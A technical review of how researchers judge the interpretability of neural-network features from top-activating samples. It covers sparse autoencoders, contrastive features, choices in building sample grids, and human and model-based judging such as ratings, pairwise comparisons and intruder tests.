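# Judging feature interpretability by the semantic consistency of top-activating samples

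## What top-activating samples are and what they are meant to show

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number will stand for. A common way to find out is to run the network on a large collection of images or texts, sort the collection by the value of one number, and look at the inputs with the highest values, called the top-activating samples. If the first nine are all photographs of dogs' faces, the number probably has something to do with dogs' faces. The degree to which the samples share one meaning is their semantic consistency. The method needs no labels and no changes to the network, which helps explain why researchers have relied on it for more than a decade, first for image classifiers and now for language models as well. They use it both to guess what a single number stands for and to draw conclusions about how the whole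 network stores information.

### From an input to a vector

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an image classifier whose input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the photograph. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and the layer then replaces every negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. Later layers do much the same with the previous layer's output. The fifth layer outputs 256 grids of 6 by 6 numbers, 9,216 in all. These numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector, the layer's representation of the photograph. A language model produces such a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so a sample for a language model is usually a token with the text around it.

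A feature dimension is one coordinate of a representation, such as a neuron, an output channel of a convolutional layer, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A channel has a value at every position in the image, so the researcher has to reduce these values to one number, such as the maximum, before ranking images by it.

More generally, any unit vector $v$ in the space of activations is a direction, and an input with activation vector $x$ has the value $v \cdot x$ along it. When $v$ lies on a coordinate axis, the dot product picks out one feature dimension. Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words, as an example where they do not. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$ and building $M^{-1}$ into the weights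 that follow changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, which gives training some incentive to line meanings up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will line up. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged, and hold that it makes sense to ask whether a single neuron is interpretable only in a privileged basis.

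After a ReLU, a dimension is active on an input when its value is above zero. In practice, people set a small threshold. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, treats magnitudes below 0.00001 as zero. Without a ReLU or a similar function, nearly every dimension is non-zero on every input, so one can still rank the samples by value but can't use non-zero values to distinguish the inputs on which a dimension is active.

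### Contrastive features and sparse autoencoders

Contrastive learning trains an encoder $f$ on images without labels. Two random alterations of the same image, such as two different crops, make a positive pair $(x, x_+)$, and alterations of other images serve as negatives $x^-_i$. Write $s_+$ for the dot product of the two vectors in the positive pair, and $s_i$ for the dot product of $f(x)$ with the vector of the $i$-th negative. A standard training loss is then

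$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{\,s_i - s_+}\Big)$$

which falls when positive pairs have large dot products and negative pairs small ones. The loss depends on nothing but dot products, and rotations leave those unchanged: for any rotation matrix $R$, $(Rf(x))^\top Rf(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$. Wang and colleagues draw the consequence that ordinary contrastive training cannot tie a meaning to a particular axis. Suppose an encoder maps every bird to $(1, 0)$ and every plane to $(0, 1)$. Rotate by 45 degrees and birds land on $(0.71, 0.71)$, planes on $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The loss is the same, but the second coordinate now has the same value for both, and its top-activating samples will be a jumble of birds and planes. (Non-negative contrastive learning, the method that gives their paper its title, forbids negative coordinates in order to rule out such rotations.)

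A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, write an activation vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here each $d_i$ is a direction in the original activation space, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_i$, so that only a few latents are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model. *ESSI* (2026), which presents a search method for SAE concepts, gives the usual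 reason for studying latents instead of neurons, which is that one neuron can be active on seemingly unrelated concepts. SAEs began with language models, but people now train them on the embeddings of vision models too. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does this, and its main measure of success is how similar each latent's top-activating images are to one another.

### Monosemantic, polysemantic, disentangled

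A dimension is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. Bricken and colleagues found an SAE latent that is active almost exclusively on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu.

A polysemantic dimension responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts with no common element, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle likeness between cats and cars.

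Elhage and colleagues suggest that training produces polysemantic neurons because of superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost-orthogonal directions. This causes some interference, which does little harm when each concept is rare, but it means that the concepts cannot all have their own neurons. Bricken and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can lower the loss even without superposition. In their toy case, four equally likely contexts each call for a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron is on only for context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

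Disentanglement is a property of a whole representation, in which each underlying factor of the data has its own dimension and each dimension carries one factor. For example, if drawings of a square vary only in the square's size and brightness, a representation whose first number follows size and whose second follows brightness is disentangled. Rotating this representation by 45 degrees makes both numbers mixtures of size and brightness, though no information is lost.

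### From the first image networks to the present

Searching for the stimuli that most excite a unit is older than deep learning, and Olah and colleagues count it among the classic methods of visual neuroscience. Zeiler and Fergus developed an influential version for deep image networks. For a random subset of channels in each layer, they found the nine strongest activations over a validation set, cut out the image patches that caused them, and showed each patch beside a reconstruction of the pattern in it that had excited the channel. They made each reconstruction by running the network's operations backwards from the activation to the pixels. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. As a check, they slid a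 grey square over some images, and the activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part shown in the reconstruction.

The nine patches that most activated one of their fifth-layer channels appeared to have little in common. The reconstructions suggested that the channel was responding to the grass in the background, which a viewer comparing the foreground objects would have missed.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowd workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, masking everything except the region that activated it. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours up to scenes. The share of fitting images was the unit's precision, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. One network had been trained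 only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and bookstores, without object labels, yet many of its units picked out beds, lamps or people.

Other work still relied on informal inspection. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) listed the subjectivity of such readings as a major limitation, since the inventors of a visualization method were typically also the ones interpreting its output. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched units to concepts by measuring how well the region where a unit is active overlaps with a segmentation of the concept, such as the airplanes in an image. It then displayed the five highest-activating images beside the label only as illustration.

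SAEs revived the practice at a much larger scale because they produce thousands of unlabeled latents. Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages with activating text for every latent they trained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work that explains networks by their internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this line of research from Zeiler and Fergus to SAEs on models with billions of parameters. Grids of top-activating images are still routine. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) includes them for SAE latents from three current vision and vision-language models to complement its numerical scores.

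Contrastive learning research has come to rely more on the grid. Wang and colleagues open their paper with one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each column shows the top-activating samples of one dimension. Columns from ordinary contrastive learning mix deer with airplanes, while those from the non-negative version mostly stay within a class, which the caption describes as "indicating better feature disentanglement." *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) builds on that method and uses a class-based consistency score as one of two main joint measures of "interpretability and disentanglement."

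### Three claims that rest on the same grid

That caption goes from a few tidy columns to a property of the whole representation in half a sentence. On the way it passes over three different claims:

1. This dimension has a meaning that one can name.
2. This dimension has only that meaning.
3. The representation as a whole is disentangled.

Each needs more evidence than the one above it.

Top-activating samples are best at suggesting a nameable meaning, but a set of samples usually shares several properties at once. If every image in a column is a bird against a clear sky, the dimension may respond to birds, flight, or the colour blue, and the grid alone cannot show which. Images of birds on the ground and of empty skies would separate these possibilities. Olah and colleagues remark that people in the field often lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture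 detector that happens to correlate with the object. The channel that followed grass presents a related problem, because its samples share a real common element that is easy to overlook.

The claim that a dimension has only one meaning covers every input that activates it. A column with both cats and cars refutes the claim, but a column of only cats does not establish it, because cars might activate the dimension a little less strongly, or the collection might contain few cars. For a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, Olah and colleagues supplemented dataset examples with six other kinds of evidence, including artificial curves drawn at controlled angles, the weights that compute the response, and a replacement circuit with weights set by hand. They still could not fully rule out that some rare second stimulus also activates these neurons.

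Bricken and colleagues asked whether Arabic script is usually present when their Arabic-script latent is active (specificity), whether the latent is usually active when the script is present (sensitivity), and whether the latent has a fitting effect on the model's output. They consider specificity more important for ruling out polysemanticity, and they measured it over all tokens, not just the top ones. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This is strong evidence of specificity, but they had picked the latent partly because a script is easy to define by its characters. Most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such simple test. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. No collection of samples can show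 causal relevance without an intervention on the network.

What counts as one meaning also depends on who is judging. Cui and colleagues consider a dimension perfectly disentangled if it is active for exactly one class, so they treat a dimension that responds to blue sky behind both birds and planes as a conflicting feature. Someone looking at its top images would probably label it "sky" and call it monosemantic. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no human name, so a dimension could also have a single meaning even if nobody can caption its top images.

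Judging disentanglement requires accounting for all the dimensions and all the factors, and a representation can fall short even when its individual dimensions are easy to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network that Zhou and colleagues studied, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 detected no object. The lamp units might still count as disentangled if each responds to its own type of lamp, but someone has to fix the list of factors before looking at the units, or any set of readable units will pass. In the small language model, Arabic script is also split across latents. The main latent is inactive on some instances of the prefix that means "the", and a different Arabic-script latent is active in exactly those places. Both latents would produce a clean set of top samples. Wang and colleagues measured disentanglement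 separately from the grid, with scores computed on photographs and on synthetic shapes whose factors they knew.

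## Choosing the dataset, the dimensions and the samples to display

Making a grid of top-activating samples involves several choices, most of which affect what a viewer will conclude. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced the object detector R-CNN, contains an early example. The researchers ran about 10 million regions of held-out images through the network, sorted the regions by the activation of one unit, dropped those that overlapped too much with a higher-ranked region, and displayed the top 16. They didn't average the regions because an average hides the different kinds of things a unit responds to. One unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, which is easy to see in its row of 16.

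### The dataset

Held-out inputs, which the network did not see in training, are the safer choice. A network can memorise individual training images, and a strong response to a memorised image may reveal little about how the dimension responds to new ones. With an SAE, both the network's training set and the SAE's are best avoided.

The dataset also determines which concepts can turn up at all, as Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUNE*, which presents a method for splitting polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. In a dataset without violins, a violin dimension will look like something else, or like nothing. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model Gemma 2 9B, in passages of 256 tokens, and found that 15% of the latents in a large SAE were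 never active. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with short passages from the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data.

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of dataset had little effect on the scores of written descriptions of latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly steady average scores across four text collections, but the scores of individual latents varied a lot. On one metric, the ten best-scoring latents on the Pile overlapped less with the ten best on C4 than chance would predict, even though both collections are general web text. So a result about a particular latent may not carry over to another dataset, even if the average does.

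### One value per input

The table below has made-up values for eight images and three dimensions. Each cell gives the values at two positions, the left and right halves of the image. Dimensions 1 and 3 come after a ReLU, while dimension 2 can be negative. Image 2 is a slightly different crop of image 1.

| | Image | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog's face | 9, 1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |
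| 2 | Dog's face, recropped | 8, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Dog on a lawn | 7, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Dog on a beach | 6, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | Orange car, front | 4, 4 | −6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | Orange car, side | 3, 2 | −5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 7 | Plane in a blue sky | 1, 0 | 7, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | Ship at sea | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 2 |

Ranking images requires a single value per image. With the maximum over positions, the top three images for dimension 1, ignoring the recropped copy, all show dogs (9, 7 and 6). With the mean, the front of the car ranks second at 4, between the dog's face at 5 and the dog on the lawn at 3.5.

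The maximum favours small, strong patterns, and the mean favours patterns that fill the image, such as textures and backgrounds. This difference grows with the number of positions. On a 6 by 6 grid, a single activation of 9 with zeros elsewhere gives a mean of only 0.25, so an image with a value of 1 everywhere would rank higher by the mean. The maximum is usually better for object parts, but a single outlier is enough to put an image at the top. For text, the mean also penalises length, since one strongly active word counts for less in a long document than in a short one.

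Some researchers skip this step. Bağcı and colleagues rank single positions instead of images. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, took one random position from each image, because always taking the centre would have biased their collection towards whatever tends to be in the middle of photographs. This gave them the representative sample of a layer's activations they wanted, but it would be a poor way to find top samples because it misses the strongest position in most images. Wang and colleagues' contrastive features don't need this step because the network outputs a single vector for the whole image.

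### Ranking, and what can go wrong in it

For a signed dimension, the display should include the most negative samples as well as the most positive. Dey and colleagues used principal and independent component analysis to find directions in an image classifier's activations, and report that the positive and negative ends of such a direction represent opposite concepts. One direction went from dark-to-light edges to light-to-dark ones. In the table, dimension 2 is high for blue scenes and low for orange cars, so a viewer who sees only the top samples misses the cars. To find the negative end, one has to take each sample's minimum over positions and rank by that. Sorting the maxima in ascending order would instead select the dogs' faces, because each car has a positive value in its other half.

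Ranking by absolute value is worse than showing one end, because it mixes samples from both ends. For dimension 2 it shows a plane and two cars, which makes the dimension look polysemantic. This matters for comparisons with ordinary contrastive features, which are signed. Wang and colleagues say they took absolute values when ranking the dimensions of ordinary contrastive learning, but don't say whether they did the same when ranking the samples. If they did, the ranking could account for some of the mixture of deer and airplanes in their grid.

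A dead dimension is inactive on the whole dataset, so it has no top samples, but sorting software will return some anyway. Many programs break ties by file order, and files are often sorted by class, so a dead dimension can get a perfectly consistent grid. In the table, it would get images 1, 2 and 3, all dogs. Dimension 3 is nearly dead and would get the ship followed by two arbitrary images, so an accurate display would show the ship and two blanks.

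Dead dimensions can be common. Wang and colleagues found 86 among the 512 dimensions of one of their non-negative models and excluded them from their displays. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and kept the 17,455 latents that were active on at least 20 images. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten active examples per latent, which removed 51% of the latents for one of their two language models. Such filters are reasonable, but a statement like "most latents are consistent" then applies only to the latents that passed, so readers need to know how many were excluded.

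Near-duplicates make a grid look more consistent than it is. The top three images for dimension 1 include the same dog twice, so they provide only two pieces of evidence. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing file hashes. To find other near-duplicates, *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorization in image networks, computed a simple descriptor of each image and looked for pairs whose descriptors were very close. It counts re-encoded, resized and slightly cropped images as duplicates, but considers larger differences less clear-cut, such as those between two photographs of the same painting or consecutive frames of a video. Since a grid is meant to show what different inputs have in common, it makes sense to keep only one image from each such set, even in the less obvious cases.

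Ranking positions instead of images creates a similar problem, because one image can appear several times among the top samples. Bağcı and colleagues allow this, reasoning that different regions of an image may represent different concepts. That suits their method, which groups the positions by the upstream neurons that drive them. But a person looking at nine patches might not realise that five come from the same photograph, so a display for human viewers should either show at most one patch per image or label each patch with its source image.

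### How many samples, and from where in the range

The number of samples, K, varies widely. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine per channel and Zhou and colleagues showed 60. A small K is quick to look at but easily misses a second meaning. If a tenth of a dimension's strong activations come from a second concept, scattered evenly among the rest, the chance that all K samples miss it is $0.9^K$, which is 39% for nine samples and 0.5% for fifty. But if the dataset has only twelve images of a rare concept, a grid of fifty will contain at least 38 images of something else, even if the dimension singles out those twelve perfectly.

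A threshold lets the number of samples vary. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses all images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation. A threshold handles rare concepts better but depends heavily on the single highest value. For dimension 1, the cutoff is 7.2, which leaves only the dog's face and its copy.

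Both rules cover only the top of the activation range. An alternative is to rank the active samples by activation, divide them into equal-sized groups called quantiles, and draw some from each. A third option is to use every sample and weight it by its activation, either by computing a score such as an activation-weighted similarity or by drawing images for display with probability proportional to their activation.

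Without the copy, dimension 1 is active on six images. By maximum activation, the upper third contains the face and the lawn, the middle third the beach and the front of the car, and the lower third the side of the car and the plane. Here is what each rule displays for K = 3, with the copy removed except in the first row:

| Dimension | Rule | Displayed images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest maximum, copy kept | Dog's face, its copy, dog on a lawn |
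| 1 | Highest maximum | Dog's face, dog on a lawn, dog on a beach |
| 1 | Highest mean | Dog's face, car front, dog on a lawn |
| 1 | One random image per third | For example dog's face, car front, plane |
| 2 | Highest maximum | Plane, ship, dog on a beach |
| 2 | Lowest minimum | Car front, car side, dog's face |
| 2 | Largest absolute value | Plane, car front, car side |
| 3 | Highest maximum | Ship, two blanks |

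The top three images for dimension 1 are all dogs, but dogs make up only half of the six active images. Weighted by activation, their share is 22 out of 30, or 73%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The top three show what activates the dimension most strongly, an unweighted sample shows what a typical activation looks like, and the weighted share is a compromise that counts weak activations less than strong ones.

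Paulo and colleagues compared the first two approaches by having a language model describe each latent from examples. Descriptions based on top examples were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. They note that testing the descriptions only on top examples would have hidden this difference. Sampling at random from all active examples gave similar scores to sampling equally from ten quantiles.

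Recent work often combines top examples with examples from the rest of the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations, and takes the examples for testing a description from separate articles. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking SAE descriptions, uses five examples from each of four quantiles and no separate top group. If most of a latent's activations are weak, three of those four groups may consist of weak examples, so labelling each group with its range of activation values helps the viewer.

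Drawing examples at random adds noise that a fixed top K does not have. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples from the same text collection, the ten or twenty best-scoring latents did not reliably overlap with those from the first draw on three of their four metrics. They recommend repeating the draw and reporting the text collection, the number of examples, how they were selected, and the number of draws.

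### Whole inputs, crops and marked tokens

Showing both the whole image and a crop around the activation peak is usually best, because the whole image doesn't indicate which part mattered and the crop removes the context. A patch of grey metal, for example, is hard to identify until the viewer sees that it is next to the landing gear. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) saves the 50 top patches for each latent along with the full photographs.

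The right size for a crop depends on the layer. In R-CNN, a unit in the fifth layer takes input from 195 by 195 pixels of a 227 by 227 image, so a crop that includes everything that could have influenced the unit covers most of the image. A tighter crop looks more precise but may cut out what the unit responded to. Contrastive features for whole images have no peak position to crop around, so their samples have to be shown whole.

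Text samples are usually shown as short passages with the active tokens marked. Paulo and colleagues use 32 tokens and expect this length to fail for latents that depend on longer passages. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens cannot influence an activation, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cuts each example off at the active token and includes up to 32 tokens before it. Marking every active token the same way makes weak and strong activations look alike. Kim and colleagues avoid this by shading each token by its activation strength.

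### Which dimensions to show

A paper has room for perhaps ten columns out of hundreds or thousands, and how the researchers pick them can matter more than anything above. For their opening grid, Wang and colleagues ranked dimensions by expected activation, which they define as

$$\mathrm{EA}(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right]$$

The expected activation of dimension $i$ is its average value after scaling each image's vector to length one. The researchers believe that dimensions with high expected activation represent class semantics, while those with low values are rare and noisy. The grid therefore shows the dimensions they had most reason to expect to be consistent.

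The rule also affects the two methods differently. In one experiment, where positive pairs were different images of the same class, the non-negative model's activity was concentrated in about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The ordinary model's dimensions all had nearly the same expected activation. If this also holds for the models in the grid, the rule selects the best columns from the non-negative model and a nearly arbitrary set from the ordinary one.

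According to an appendix, the paper's other results use randomly selected dimensions and samples. But the samples can't be random in the grids for two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, because those grids show the samples with the largest values. Their captions include the phrase "sorted according to activation values", which could refer to the samples or to the dimensions.

A grid sorted by expected activation can show that consistent dimensions exist and are among the most heavily used, which is useful to know if the model relies mostly on those dimensions, but it can't show how common they are. A random selection can be used to estimate that, with a precision limited by its size. If ten randomly selected dimensions are all consistent, as many as 26% of all dimensions could still be inconsistent at the 95% confidence level, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

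The paper's disentanglement scores give an idea of how large the effect of selection can be. The score measures how much information about the image a dimension carries that the others do not. The best dimension scored 7.43 in the non-negative model and 0.88 in the ordinary one, and the best hundred averaged 3.87 and 0.69. Across all 2,048 dimensions, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. The dimensions outside the best hundred therefore averaged about 0.3 in the non-negative model and 0.46 in the ordinary one, though dead dimensions may account for some of that gap.

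Selecting dimensions by how strongly they activate has a similar effect. Dreyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a latent's activation on its top 20 images and how visually similar those images were. Most latents had low values on both. The aircraft study picks the 100 latents with the highest mean activation over their top 50 patches, so the patches for each latent are probably more alike than average. The R-CNN paper shows only six hand-picked units out of 256. It describes them as a representative sample, but readers can't check that.

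Showing a selected group and a random group side by side avoids the problem with little extra work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with the 100 latents whose removal damages the model most and 100 random active latents.

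## Having people or models judge whether the samples belong together

Once a grid is finished, a person or model has to judge whether its samples share a meaning. The judge can describe the samples, rate them, compare them with another grid, or try to pick out a sample that doesn't belong. These tasks measure different things. For example, judges might give vague, conflicting descriptions of a set of oddly curved shapes but still easily spot a straight line among them.

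### Descriptions and ratings

In a free description task, the judge writes down what the samples have in common, which measures how easy the shared meaning is to name. A single description is weak evidence, because people can find something to write about almost any set of images. The evidence is stronger when several people independently write the same thing. In a rating task, the judge instead scores how well the samples belong together, usually on a four- or five-point scale.

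In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four people and two AI models rate sets of four images generated to activate SAE latents from the vision model DINOv3. Three methods generated sets for each of 100 latents. The raters described each set and scored it from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. All six gave the same method the highest average, but they agreed much less about the other two. One person gave the images from a method called MACO an average of 2.77 and another gave them 1.02, and these two people also disagreed about whether MACO was better than the third method. An average rating is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and it is safer to compare sets that the same people have rated. A rating of 1 could also mean either that the images had no visible concept in common or that they were too unclear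 to judge, so a method could raise its ratings just by making sharper images.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to rate SAE latents from text samples. A score of 5 means a clear pattern with no deviating examples, 3 means a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, and 1 means no discernible pattern. The published samples for one latent are a book recommendation, a remark about modular code, and a tip about using several proxy sources. GPT-4o described them as "a consistent pattern of diverse contexts" with minor deviations, and cited the small differences in activation value as support, although those differences have nothing to do with the content. The remark about modular code also appears, word for word, among the samples for a latent that GPT-4o associated with calculations and programming.

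A rating task has no wrong answers, so a judge can keep broadening the theme until it covers every sample. Mixing in scrambled sets, whose samples come from different latents, can detect this. If the scrambled sets also get ratings of 4, then a 4 is not evidence that the samples belong together.

### Choosing the more coherent of two grids

Comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters, because the judge only has to say which of two image grids is more coherent. Bağcı and colleagues used them to compare a vision model's original neurons with 11 alternative sets of units, including several kinds of SAE. They sampled 50 units per method and made a grid of the nine top-activating images for each unit. Three vision-language models judged each pair of grids twice, with the positions swapped in case a judge favoured one side, and the majority decided the winner. They ran the whole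 procedure three times, so each judge made 19,800 comparisons.

For the model DINOv2, a matrix factorisation called Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons, the original neurons won 43%, and a basic SAE won 35%. These figures rank the methods but don't show how many of their units are coherent, because judges pick a winner even when both grids are jumbled or both are perfect. A method's win rate also depends on which other methods it is compared with. On a second vision model, Semi-NMF won only 47%.

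The researchers published the judges' reasoning for one comparison. All three judges preferred a grid of dogs to a jumbled grid, which seems right, but they variously described one image in the jumbled grid as a roof, solar thermal tubes or bamboo. Judges can evidently agree on an easy verdict while disagreeing about what the images show. That disagreement would matter more for a grid with a subtle theme.

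### The intruder test

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder test in 2009 to evaluate topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into lists of related words. People saw several words from one list mixed with a word that didn't belong, and had to pick out the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in *goal, referee, butter, striker, penalty*, but people can only guess if the list has no theme.

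Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE latents. They chose it because the judge never has to name the theme. In their view, a latent is interpretable if people can intuitively tell active from inactive examples, even if nobody can sum up the difference in a sentence. A trial works as follows:

1. Pick one of the latent's ten activation quantiles, or deciles, at random.
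2. Draw four text samples of 32 tokens from that decile and mark the active tokens.
3. Add an intruder, a sample that activates other latents but not this one, and mark random tokens in it, about as many as in the other samples.
4. Shuffle the five samples and ask the judge which is the intruder.

The latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

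The researchers themselves judged 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their average accuracy was 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. So people can recognise most of these latents to some degree, and not just from their top samples.

A high score doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent responds equally to dogs and cars, and the intruder is a boat. Half the time, the four genuine samples split three to one, such as three dogs and a car, and the judge has to guess between the car and the boat. Otherwise, the four all match or form two pairs, so the boat is the only image without a partner. A careful judge would therefore be right 75% of the time, which is better than the human average in the study. Even with three equally common meanings,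 the expected accuracy is 56%.

Drawing all four samples from the same decile can also hide a mixture. If a latent activates strongly only on dogs and weakly only on cars, the intruder is easy to spot in every trial. Paulo and Belrose also ran a variant in which all five samples activate the latent but the intruder comes from a different decile. If the meaning didn't vary with activation strength, judges would do no better than chance, which is 20%. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a sample from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it found the strong sample only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the weak samples differ so much from one another that one of them looks like the intruder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents can't be simple on-off detectors of a single concept.

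### How many trials a score needs

With five options, a judge who guesses is right one time in five, so the chance level is 0.2. A score based on a few trials can be far from the true accuracy. Five correct answers out of ten, for example, give a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.81. If the judge is guessing, the probability of at least $k$ correct answers in $n$ independent trials is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\, 0.8^{\,n-j}$$

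To tell an accuracy of 0.5 from chance, find the smallest $k$ for which this probability is below 5%, and then work out how often a latent with a true accuracy of 0.5 would reach it:

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Probability of reaching this if the true accuracy is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 17 | 7 | 83% |
| 21 | 8 | 91% |
| 40 | 13 | 99% |

It takes at least 17 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting such a latent, and at least 21 to have a 90% chance. The human judge in Paulo and Belrose's study saw 10 to 20 trials for a typical latent, which is borderline for judging a single latent but enough for estimating an average over 56 of them.

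Testing many latents requires a stricter threshold, since up to one in twenty meaningless latents will pass at the 5% level. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, with 24 to 54 trials each. At the 5% level, 61 latents (43%) passed. They instead required an accuracy of at least 0.5, which a guessing judge reaches with a probability of about 0.001 in 24 trials, and only 17 latents (12%) were counted as interpretable. With 24 trials, however, a latent whose true accuracy is exactly 0.5 would fail this stricter threshold 42% of the time.

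These calculations treat the trials as independent, which is only roughly true. In the Boltz-1 study, six trials shared a pool of at most eight samples per decile, so the same samples came up repeatedly, and the real uncertainty is probably larger than the binomial formula gives.

### Cues that give the intruder away

An intruder trial is informative only if the judge has to use the meaning of the samples to find the intruder. The Boltz-1 study shows several ways this can fail. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each sample was a stretch of 33 residues with the active ones marked, and the judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

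An intruder may itself activate the latent. Jedryszek and Crook took intruders from proteins that had not supplied any of the latent's own samples, but the latent was still active somewhere in the intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%). Leaving out these trials changed the overall accuracy only from 0.343 to 0.340. The judge was right in 38% of them and 34% of the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the analysis had reported a larger gap because it matched the judge's answers to the wrong trials. Such intruders can still affect the result for an individual latent. One latent was active on the intruder in 22 of its 24 trials and passed the threshold only when those 22 were excluded. Checking the latent's value on every candidate intruder, as Paulo and Belrose did, prevents this.

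The marks were a much more serious risk. An intruder should have no active residues, so the researcher has to choose other residues to mark. Marking the right number at random can reveal the intruder, because every genuine sample was centred on a peak of activation and so always had its middle residue marked, while a randomly marked intruder usually didn't. A rule that picked the sample with an unmarked middle found the intruder 80.4% of the time, without any information about the amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying the marks from an unused genuine sample onto the intruder, after which a rule that used only the positions of the marks scored 20.4%, almost exactly chance. The number of marks still gave a slight hint. The judge's accuracy was 0.48 when the intruder's number of marks stood out and 0.32 otherwise, which added about 0.03 to its overall accuracy.

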